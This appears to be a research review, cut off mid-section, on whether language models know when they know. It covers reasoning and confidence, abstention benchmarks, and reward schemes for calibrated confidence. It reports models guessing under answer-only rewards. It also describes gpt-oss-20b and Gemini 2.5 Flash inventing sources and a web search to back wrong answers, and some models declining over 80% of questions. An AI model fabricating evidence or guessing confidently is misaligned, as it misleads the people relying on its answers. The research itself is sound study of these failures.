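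Both studies that compared a model's stated confidence with the correctness of its own answers found that the confidence was more accurate when the model reasoned first. In both, the improvement was clearest on factual questions, where reasoning adds little to the accuracy of the answers. The other three studies give good reason to doubt certainty after reasoning, but none tested whether reasoning makes stated confidence a better guide to the model's own errors.

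The kind of reasoning also matters. A factual question often has a few plausible answers, such as Solon, Cleisthenes and Pericles, and comparing them shows how plausible the alternatives are. When a model instead judges how well scientists have established a claim, it can easily think of reasons why a plausible statement from an official report would be well supported, and it may find few against it. Its reasoning would then resemble the one-sided chains that made R1-Distill-Qwen overconfident. Lacombe and colleagues didn't analyze what Gemini wrote, so this explanation is a guess.

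The effect of reasoning length is the hardest to determine. People tend to be less confident when a task demands more effort, but can become more confident when they choose to put in more. For models, most of the improvement in the accuracy of stated confidence seems to come from the first stretch of reasoning, even when someone else requires it. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, the factual questions needed little more than 200 tokens of reasoning, and the comparison was with no reasoning at all.

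Yoon and colleagues let their models finish reasoning, then added "Wait" to make them continue, and found no reliable further improvement in the Brier score on NonambigQA. By the time a model stops on its own, it may already have written down the alternatives it can recall, in which case more text would mostly repeat them or elaborate on the chosen one.

Althoubi describes a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues in which pushing a reasoning model past its natural stopping point made its answers vary more and lowered its accuracy. Althoubi also cites a study by Mei and colleagues, which found that reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply. That conflicts with the steady improvement that Yoon and colleagues saw along the chain. Differences in the models, the questions or the way of lengthening the reasoning could explain the conflict.

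Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or small open ones. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning grew with model size, which suggests it should persist in stronger models, but nobody seems to have repeated their full comparison on the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is Kale's comparison of newer models before and after reasoning, which found mostly modest gains but can't separate the benefit of considering alternatives from the benefit of having an answer to judge.

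## Does reasoning make a model better at declining to answer?

Reasoning first usually makes a model's stated confidence a better guide to its errors, at least on factual questions. But a model that detects its own doubt must also act on it. Suppose a model estimates that its answer has a probability $p$ of being right, and a test gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for "I don't know". The expected score for answering is

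$$p-(1-p)=2p-1,$$

so the model should answer when $p$ is above 0.5 and decline otherwise. A model that answers whenever $p$ is above 0.1 will make many errors that it had every reason to expect, even if its estimates are perfect.

If reasoning moves the model's confidence estimates for right and wrong answers further apart, the model can decline more of the questions it would get wrong. If reasoning instead raises all the estimates, the model starts answering questions it used to decline, and many of the new answers will be wrong.

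The reason for declining matters too, because some questions have no answer and others have an answer the model may not know. A model can decline to say when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* by recognizing that he didn't write it, without judging its own memory. The same is true of the unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset. But the year in which a particular professor won an award is on record somewhere, so a model has to judge whether it knows the year.

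### Questions nobody could answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, which contains 20 datasets and over 35,000 questions. Some of the questions have no known answer or contain a false assumption. Others are ambiguous, depend on opinion, concern events after the model's training or leave out necessary information. The researchers created some of the questions with missing information by removing everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems.

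Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. (Asking for clarification or correcting a false assumption also counts as declining.) They compared two reasoning models with the chat models from which developers had made them:

| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
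| Qwen2.5 32B (chat) | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The paper describes this as a 24% drop in abstention, meaning an average drop of 24 percentage points. The reasoning models declined to answer about a third fewer of the unanswerable questions.

Precision, the share of a model's refusals that were appropriate, was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so the models rarely declined a question they should have answered. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the language model that marked the replies could see whether each question called for a refusal. The marking model agreed with human markers 88% of the time.

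Reasoning may not be responsible for the whole drop in recall. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 0.66, close to the 0.69 of its chat model GPT-4o. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested published copies of Tülu 3 from different stages of its training. The last stage, which rewards right answers to problems that a program can check, lowered recall by only one or two points. They also added "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning, which may have discouraged the model from saying that there was no answer.

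Comparing one model at several reasoning budgets avoids some of these problems. When the researchers limited s1.1's reasoning to between 512 and 4,096 tokens, larger budgets made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its recall didn't improve on one set of school mathematics problems and fell on another. For o1, recall on graduate-level science questions was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high, and it changed by at most 0.03 on two sets of mathematics problems. Longer reasoning therefore didn't reliably help either model decline, though it didn't always hurt.

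### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

One mathematics problem was to find how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving when it is 3 meters above the ground. The researchers had deleted the length of the ladder and the speed of its base. In its reasoning, s1.1 noted several times that the length was missing. It then tried 5 meters, because textbooks often use that length, and then other lengths, looking for one that would produce one of the four options. None did, but it still gave 6√2 meters per second as its final answer. The model had detected the missing information, so this was a failure of control rather than monitoring.

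This happened often enough to affect the averages. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubt anywhere in the reasoning as a refusal, recall rose but precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose developers encourage it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Its reasoning also contains doubt when the question is answerable, so a model that declined whenever it expressed doubt would withhold many correct answers.

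The researchers also tried a prompt that describes when to decline, which increased recall for both chat and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. They doubt that such a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. But the prompt didn't identify the defective questions, so the models must have been able to recognize more of them than they had been declining.

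### Questions this model can't answer

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on questions that do have answers. They used 800 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which resemble web searches, and 824 from FRAMES, which require combining several facts. The models couldn't search the web. The prompt told most of them to answer only if they were sure. The researchers left that instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because those two declined over 80% of the questions when given it.

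Six models could also answer with little or no reasoning. The table shows how their SimpleQA results changed with a modest amount of reasoning turned on. The last two columns can be calculated from the published percentages of right and wrong answers.

| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Right, of those answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 → 41 | 25 → 15 | 55 → 44 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 → 22 | 82 → 41 | 3 → 37 | 15 → 35 |
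| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 → 22 | 29 → 48 | 58 → 30 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 → 26 | 38 → 46 | 40 → 28 | 38 → 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 → 3 | 77 → 30 | 19 → 67 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4 → 3 | 49 → 33 | 47 → 64 | 8 → 9 |

Qwen3 8B is the clearest case of better abstention. With reasoning, it didn't recall more facts, but it stopped answering most of the questions it would have got wrong. It lost very few right answers in the process, whereas withholding the same number of answers at random would have lost more than half of them. Gemini and Claude mostly just declined fewer questions, and the answers they gave were about as likely to be right as before.

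Reasoning beyond this first stretch did little to improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets. The share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly often grew with effort. It rose by 9 percentage points in GPT-5, 12 in o3-mini, over 15 in GPT-5 mini and 25 in OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4.4 points in Grok-3 mini and by over 12 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

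Zhao and colleagues also found that 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort. When wrong answers became rarer, it was mostly because the models had begun to decline. Of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided at high effort, 93.1% became refusals and the rest became right answers. This is partly to be expected, since a model that seldom gets such questions right has few right answers to lose. Still, a large rise in wrong answers with little change in accuracy means that nearly all the extra answers were wrong, and that the model had become more certain without becoming better at telling what it knew.

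Declining at low effort doesn't necessarily show better monitoring, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined because its small budget ran out before it had finished trying to recall the answer. On FRAMES, extra reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 71.5% of the errors it avoided with a larger budget became right answers.

### From "maybe" to "fairly sure"

The published reasoning of gpt-oss-20b shows how extra thought can turn a refusal into a wrong answer. The model was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an association for AI research. At low reasoning effort, it considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined to answer.

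At high effort, the model went through several years between 2003 and 2011 and wrote that the award came "maybe in 2005". It then wrote that Mylopoulos's CV might list that year, and soon used this guess as evidence. Next it wrote that it remembered the association's website listing him among the 2005 Fellows. It answered 2005, describing itself as "fairly sure". The correct answer is 1993, which the model had ruled out early on by wrongly stating that the association named its first Fellows in 2001.

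This text contains no new evidence about the award. Each step repeats the guess with an invented source, and the model treats the repetition as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked for the amount of a bond set in a Florida case in 2006. With 256 tokens it declined to answer, but with 512 it made up a web search, reported that CNN and *The New York Times* both gave the amount as $2 million, and answered with that figure. The correct amount was $3,000.

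Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their statistical evidence for it is weaker than the examples. When gpt-oss-20b answered SimpleQA questions incorrectly, its final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They interpret this as the model settling on its mistake earlier. But the reasoning was over eight times as long at high effort, so the answer probably appeared after more tokens than at low effort.

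### What longer thought can't supply

The researchers also prove a limit on what reasoning can achieve. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. Let $A$ be the right answer to a question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model and $\hat R$ its final response after any amount of reasoning. Then

$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\le I(A;\hat p\mid c),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The response can't contain more information about the answer than the model already had. If $m$ answers are equally likely, the chance of failing to give the right one is at least

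$$1-\frac{I(A;\hat p\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}.$$

For a birthday that the model has never seen, $I$ is 0 and $m$ is 365, so it must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. (The true figure is 364 in 365, because this bound is loose.)

The theorem limits accuracy, and refusals count as failures. It doesn't prevent a model from discovering, by thinking longer, that it doesn't know the answer. Two further experiments suggest what kind of computation would help a model discover this.

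In one study, GPT-5 mini answered 200 hard research questions. With a search tool, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not improve its accuracy, and its wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points.

In the other, Zhao and colleagues asked five models each question up to 15 times and took the most common reply. Wrong answers became rarer in all five, by about 8 points in GPT-5 mini and over 15 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the avoided errors became refusals, at least 70% of them in GPT-5 mini and o3-mini. A likely reason is that wrong guesses differ from one another, while refusals all count as the same reply. If six of the 15 replies are "I don't know" and the other nine are split among four years, with at most three for any year, "I don't know" wins.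 In a single long chain of reasoning, by contrast, gpt-oss-20b's guess of 2005 stayed in the text, and the model went on to reason in its favor.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Models have become much more factually reliable since those experiments. A model's score on the AA-Omniscience benchmark is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, as in the opening example. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis later gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 44 on the same version.

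On a newer version with harder questions, the leading models had quite different thresholds for answering. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and scored 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54. Its hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and under 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered over a third. Gemini answered fewer questions, and may have had less knowledge, but it scored higher because it made so few errors.

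These figures don't show how much of Gemini's caution comes from reasoning. For that, one needs the same model at different settings, and the published leaders include a few such pairs:

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, score (high, extra high) | 44 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5, score (extra high, maximum) | 35 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5, right answers (extra high, maximum) | 60% | 61% |
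| Claude Fable 5.1, right answers (extra high, maximum) | 67% | 68% |

The figures for Claude Opus 5, from an August 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, imply that wrong answers fell from about 25% to 24%. So the small benefit from extra reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 seems to persist, but the rise in wrong answers doesn't appear here. But these pairs compare only the highest settings, and the large increases in 2025 came between low and high effort. A fair test would run Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 across their whole range of effort settings.

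More capable models also aren't necessarily more cautious. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but it also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points. In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne gave 12 frontier models and 460 people seven tasks that involved judging uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. A model's accuracy didn't predict how well it did on these tasks, and very accurate models routinely approved their own errors.

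### Letting a program act on the doubt

If a model's confidence ratings are useful but the model doesn't act on them, another program could. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) first asked nine models to rate their confidence before and after solving problems. The ratings predicted which answers were right, but the models didn't consistently reason for more or less time when their confidence was low. That alone doesn't prove poor control, because spending little effort can be sensible on a hopeless problem as well as on an easy one.

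They then built a program that uses both confidence ratings to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 should stop or try again. A small classifier, fitted on 100 separate problems, makes the decision. On each new attempt, the model sees the earlier answers, their confidence ratings and the reasons for those ratings, but not the earlier reasoning, which might anchor it to a mistake. If there are several attempts, the model compares them and picks one without seeing the ratings.

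Across 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Always making four attempts and combining them raised accuracy to only 53.7% and cost nearly twice as much. The ratings helped identify which answers to trust. In a test on 100 problems, when the program stopped after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when it stopped at random.

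It is less certain that the ratings produced the gain in accuracy. In the same test, the full program solved 47.0% of the problems, and retrying at random with the same number of attempts solved 45.7%. The full program's 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 57%, so a 1.3-point difference is very weak evidence that the ratings helped.

The ratings also varied far more between problems (a standard deviation of 0.270) than between attempts at the same problem (a median standard deviation of 0.048). They indicated which problems were hard for the model, which is enough for deciding whether to answer at all, but they barely indicated which attempts had succeeded.

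Cao and colleagues didn't test abstention, since their program always returns an answer, but their results suggest when it would help. When Sonnet's first rating was low, retrying raised accuracy from 16% to 42%. Under a rule that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error, answering those problems would still lose 16 points per hundred, so the program should decline them. When the first rating was medium, retrying raised accuracy from 36% to 55%, which is just enough to make answering worthwhile.

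## Can training make a model's confidence more accurate?

The accuracy of a model's confidence limits how well a program that acts on it can work. Many researchers therefore try to make that confidence more accurate through training. What the model learns depends first on what the training rewards.

### Points for answering and for declining

When a test gives points only for right answers, a model loses nothing by guessing, even if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among the well-known tests that grade this way.

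Developers often use the same score in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. As a result, "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure," says Mehul Damani, a doctoral student at MIT, in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*.

Now suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one costs $k$ points and declining scores 0. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is $p-k(1-p)$, which is positive only when

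$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

A penalty of 1 gives the threshold of 0.5 from the earlier example, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution to the task. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two methods that train models with such a penalty. TruthRL sets the penalty to 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty value. Each model learns a single threshold, so a user who wants more caution needs another model. A model's decision to answer also reveals little about how sure it is. A stated percentage would reveal more, but training would then have to reward accurate percentages.

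### Why squared error rewards honesty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward that does this. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

With a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

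$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when $q=p$. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Its expected score is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

Without the point for a right answer, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. A logarithmic penalty also favors honest confidence, but it has no upper limit. Even with the point for correctness, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score $0.5-\ln 2\approx-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0.

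Squared error rewards both calibration and discrimination, but calibration can be much easier to learn. Suppose a model gets 90% of one kind of question right and 30% of another, sees equal numbers of each, and always states 100%. The term $(q-p)^2$ then averages 0.25. If the model learns to state 60% every time, the average falls to 0.09, even though its confidence is still the same for every answer. To remove the remaining 0.09, the model has to tell the two kinds of question apart.

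### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions about supplied paragraphs, but left out some of the paragraphs it needed to answer them. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty in writing and then stated its confidence. The researchers compared it with a model rewarded only for right answers, testing both on the same kind of question (HotpotQA) and on six other datasets.

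| | HotpotQA: ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same model's token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Rewarded for accurate confidence too | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Both kinds of training raised accuracy on HotpotQA from about 40% to over 62%. Only the confidence reward produced stated confidence that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and on HotpotQA it did so no better than the token probability of the model trained with the ordinary reward. Useful information was therefore available without confidence training, which may mainly have taught the model to state it. On the other datasets, the trained confidence was clearly better than token probability but still badly calibrated, and the model sometimes gave high confidence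 to contradictory answers to the same question.

The researchers also tested the effect of the reward separately from the effect of thinking about uncertainty. When they told the confidence-trained model to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they told the ordinary model to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. So most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, although the comparison doesn't include AUROC.

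Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use a reward of $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. This is the same reward written differently. Training with it lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 on factual questions, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Lowering confidence on every question could have produced all of this. The Brier score of 0.166 is better evidence that the model can tell the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, because a model that always stated its accuracy of 0.358 would get a worse score of $0.358\times0.642=0.230$. The model may owe some of this difference to recognizing which dataset a question came from, since the test combined several.

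Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, the marker raises the expected score when $3.5p>5p-2(1-p)$, or when $p$ is below about 0.57. After training, 59% of wrong answers came with the marker, up from 38%. Accuracy also rose from 18% to 29%, but the share of responses that reached a final answer rose from 59% to almost 100%, which could account for the whole gain in accuracy.

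### Different targets before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues train a model to report its confidence before and after reasoning. The target for the first report is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed. The target for the second report, which comes after the answer, is whether that answer is right. Both rewards use squared error.

Training the two reports together was difficult because the early report's target is the same for every attempt at a question. If the model also states nearly the same early confidence each time, the attempts earn nearly the same reward for that report, leaving little difference to reinforce. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the early report by itself first.

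They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The table shows how the final report changed on mathematics and on three datasets not used in training: graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA).

| | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
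| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Discrimination improved in seven of the eight cases. The exception was the 7B model on GPQA, where ECE fell by more than three quarters but the model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, both models remained far too confident. They got about 5% of the questions right, but judging by their ECE, their average confidence was roughly 35% for one and 45% for the other.

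It is less clear that the two targets are responsible. Finlay and colleagues also trained both models with only a final report, using a reward like Damani's. On mathematics, this training gave an AUROC of 0.753 in the smaller model and 0.807 in the larger, so adding the second report helped only one of them. They also tried swapping the targets of the two reports. The original assignment gave a lower ECE than the swapped one on all three new datasets at both sizes, but a higher AUROC in only four of those six cases.

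One comparison method trained the final confidence report, given after the answer, on the model's success rate for the question, regardless of whether that answer was right. The AUROC on mathematics was still 0.793 and 0.787. Much of the information in the final report may therefore be about how hard the question is for the model, rather than about the particular answer. On the new datasets, the 7B model did revise its confidence after reasoning, but the average change was only 5 points upward for right answers and 3.6 points downward for wrong ones.

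### Agreement as the teacher

Other methods use a model's agreement with itself as the training signal. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B each training question several times and measured how often the most common answer appeared. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained each model to state that percentage. Whether an individual answer was correct affected training only through these percentages.

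They trained GPT-4.1 mini on three datasets at once, then tested it on new questions from those datasets and on three others.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (trained) | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (trained) | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (trained) | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA, medicine | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
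| LegalBench, law | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

Accuracy barely changed, so the AUROC didn't improve because the model got better at the questions. The gains on new subjects were smaller, and the one on LegalBench was not statistically significant. On TruthfulQA, discrimination improved while calibration got worse, the reverse of what happened to Finlay's 7B model on GPQA.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reward a model mainly for stating confidence that matches how consistently it gives the same answer. The model also predicts how close that match is. Responses with a better match than the model's other attempts get extra weight in training if this prediction is accurate.

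Training on 2,000 questions from a single dataset raised the average match across ten datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.60 to 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 in Qwen3 8B. Without the extra weighting, it reached 0.77 in Llama but only 0.51 in Qwen. The paper's reported improvement of "up to 63%" is the relative increase from 0.51 to 0.83 in Qwen.

These scores don't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives the same false date every time gets the highest score for stating 100% confidence. Liu and colleagues include smaller rewards for accuracy and for calibration against the facts. But the Brier score they report compares correctness with the model's consistency, so it doesn't test the stated confidence.

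*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) rewards a model for judging consistently whether it can do a task, regardless of whether those judgments are correct. The model writes tasks meant to be within or beyond its abilities, then judges each one eight times as feasible or infeasible. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority, so a model that called every task feasible would get the highest possible reward. During training, the models started to write very easy or very complicated tasks that made agreement more likely, and Kale and Dhami added filters to remove some of them.

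After 30 rounds, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's judgments that matched the label under which it had generated the task rose from 34% to 43%. Kale and Dhami's headline gain of 28% is this rise in relative terms. Llama's score on SelfAware, which penalizes both missed unanswerable questions and false alarms, rose from 56% to 63%. This is some evidence that Llama improved at more than agreeing with itself, but, as noted earlier, SelfAware mostly tests whether a model understands the questions.

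### From one kind of report to another

If training improves a model's judgment itself, the benefit should appear however the model is asked for that judgment. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a second task, in which the model chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on this task didn't improve the confidence percentages the model gave on the three new subjects. Training on percentages improved its choices between medical questions, but had no significant effect on the other two subjects. Training on both tasks gave better percentages than training on percentages alone, with AUROCs of 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66.

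The two skills seem to be largely separate, at least in the way these models learned them. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* found more transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, where training the model to choose between answering and delegating also made its stated confidence follow the uncertainty in its answer probabilities more closely. However, this comparison doesn't test whether its stated confidence matched how often its answers were right.

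In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. A right answer earned one point, and an accurate "yes" or "no" earned another. If a model has probability $p$ of answering correctly, saying "yes" scores $2p$ on average and saying "no" scores $p+(1-p)=1$, so the model should say "yes" when $p$ is above 0.5. To train across separate conversations, Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored each one, and moved the model's weights toward those of the best-scoring copies.

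After training, five small open models were better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Their $d'$, which measures this ability, ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 after. Four of the models also became more accurate, one by almost 16 percentage points, which may have made their answers easier to judge. The clearest case is Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one percentage point.

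Park and colleagues then gave the Qwen models a prompt not used in training, which told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know. The share of questions that the 3B model either answered correctly or declined when it would have been wrong rose from 60% to 78%. For the 7B model, the share rose from 60% to 67%, but answering every question would have given about 61%.

Another test used invented facts, so that the model couldn't rely on names from its original training. Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half the questions about these facts, then trained its self-judgment on real trivia. Its $d'$ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that its self-judgment draws on its own knowledge.

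The other figures make this doubtful. The model answered 51.1% of the fictional questions correctly, but its "yes" or "no" was accurate for only 49.0%. With a $d'$ of 0.65, both percentages are possible only if the model said "no" to nearly every question, including those it could answer. The improvement therefore depends on very few "yes" replies. Familiarity could also explain it, because teaching the model half the questions made them familiar.

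### Difficulty as a shortcut

Most of these experiments compare confidence across questions of very different difficulty, so a model could score well just by learning which questions are hard. Seo and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 from the question alone, and many of the trained models score within that range, although the datasets differ, so the comparison is rough.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) uses a stricter test, grouping questions by how many of three other models solved them and calculating AUROC only within each group. Across nine benchmarks and four models, stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74. A method that also used a record of the model's own past attempts reached 0.79, but another model's record didn't provide this benefit. Some questions are thus unusually hard or easy for a particular model, and anyone who kept a record of its past attempts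 could use it to help identify them.

A trained model can also rely on different things for different topics. In experiments by Yax and colleagues, the models' predictions followed accuracy on familiar topics and consistency on new ones. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, their predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73, but these came from a probe rather than a stated number.

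### After the model learns new facts

A model's knowledge can change after its developers have trained its confidence. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* tests what happens then. The researchers taught seven models new facts and measured how well each could judge whether it would answer a question correctly. They then trained that judgment on the updated model. The AUROCs were:

| | Before | After new facts | After training the judgment |
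|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

All seven models answered more questions correctly after learning the facts, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. Most of these losses were small, with the 3B model's fall of 0.220 an exception. Some models more often denied knowing answers they could give, while the larger Qwen models more often claimed to know answers they got wrong. Training them afterwards to make this judgment more than made up for the loss in all six.

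One explanation is that a model learns to map cues to confidence, and that this mapping becomes outdated when the model's knowledge changes. The table can't test this for a trained judgment, because nobody had trained these judgments before the models learned the new facts. In a second experiment that does test it, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B's judgment once, then updated the model's knowledge twice more. Without retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.776 after the first of these updates and to 0.754 after the second. Retraining after each update kept it at about 0.80.

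A judgment that always accurately reflected the model's current knowledge shouldn't need retraining. But the judgment kept most of its discrimination after both updates. It may have relied partly on question difficulty, which the updates wouldn't change much, or on an internal signal that still tracked what the model knew.

Learning new facts can also damage the cues themselves. In another experiment, ordinary training on 5,000 trivia questions raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on those questions from 68% to 87%, but lowered it on other trivia from 67% to 55%. On the other trivia, the AUROC of the model's judgment fell from 0.688 to 0.519, and the AUROC of its token probability fell from 0.730 to 0.541. An outdated map from cues to confidence can't explain the drop for token probability, which doesn't depend on such a map.

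The researchers' own, gentler method corrects only the wrong words in the model's replies and saves copies of the model as it learns. It then trains the judgment on all the copies. The right answer for the same question may be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so a judgment based only on the question couldn't fit both. On trivia outside the training data, this raised AUROC from 0.603 to 0.770, and a final stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 0.809. These figures still compare different questions, so they don't show how closely the judgment follows changes in what the model knows about a single question.

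The idea that a learned map goes out of date fits these results but only partly explains them. Some of the loss comes from damage to the cues, and part of the map remains useful after an update. Developers who add to a model's knowledge have to test its confidence again, even if its answers have improved.

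## Does introspection training give a model access to its own states?

A model trained to report its confidence accurately can give less accurate reports when its knowledge changes. If the model could consult its current state, its reports would change along with that state. Introspection training is meant to develop this more general ability by teaching a model to report on its own behavior or activations. The hope is that the model will draw on its states instead of memorizing facts about itself.

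### Predicting one's own answers

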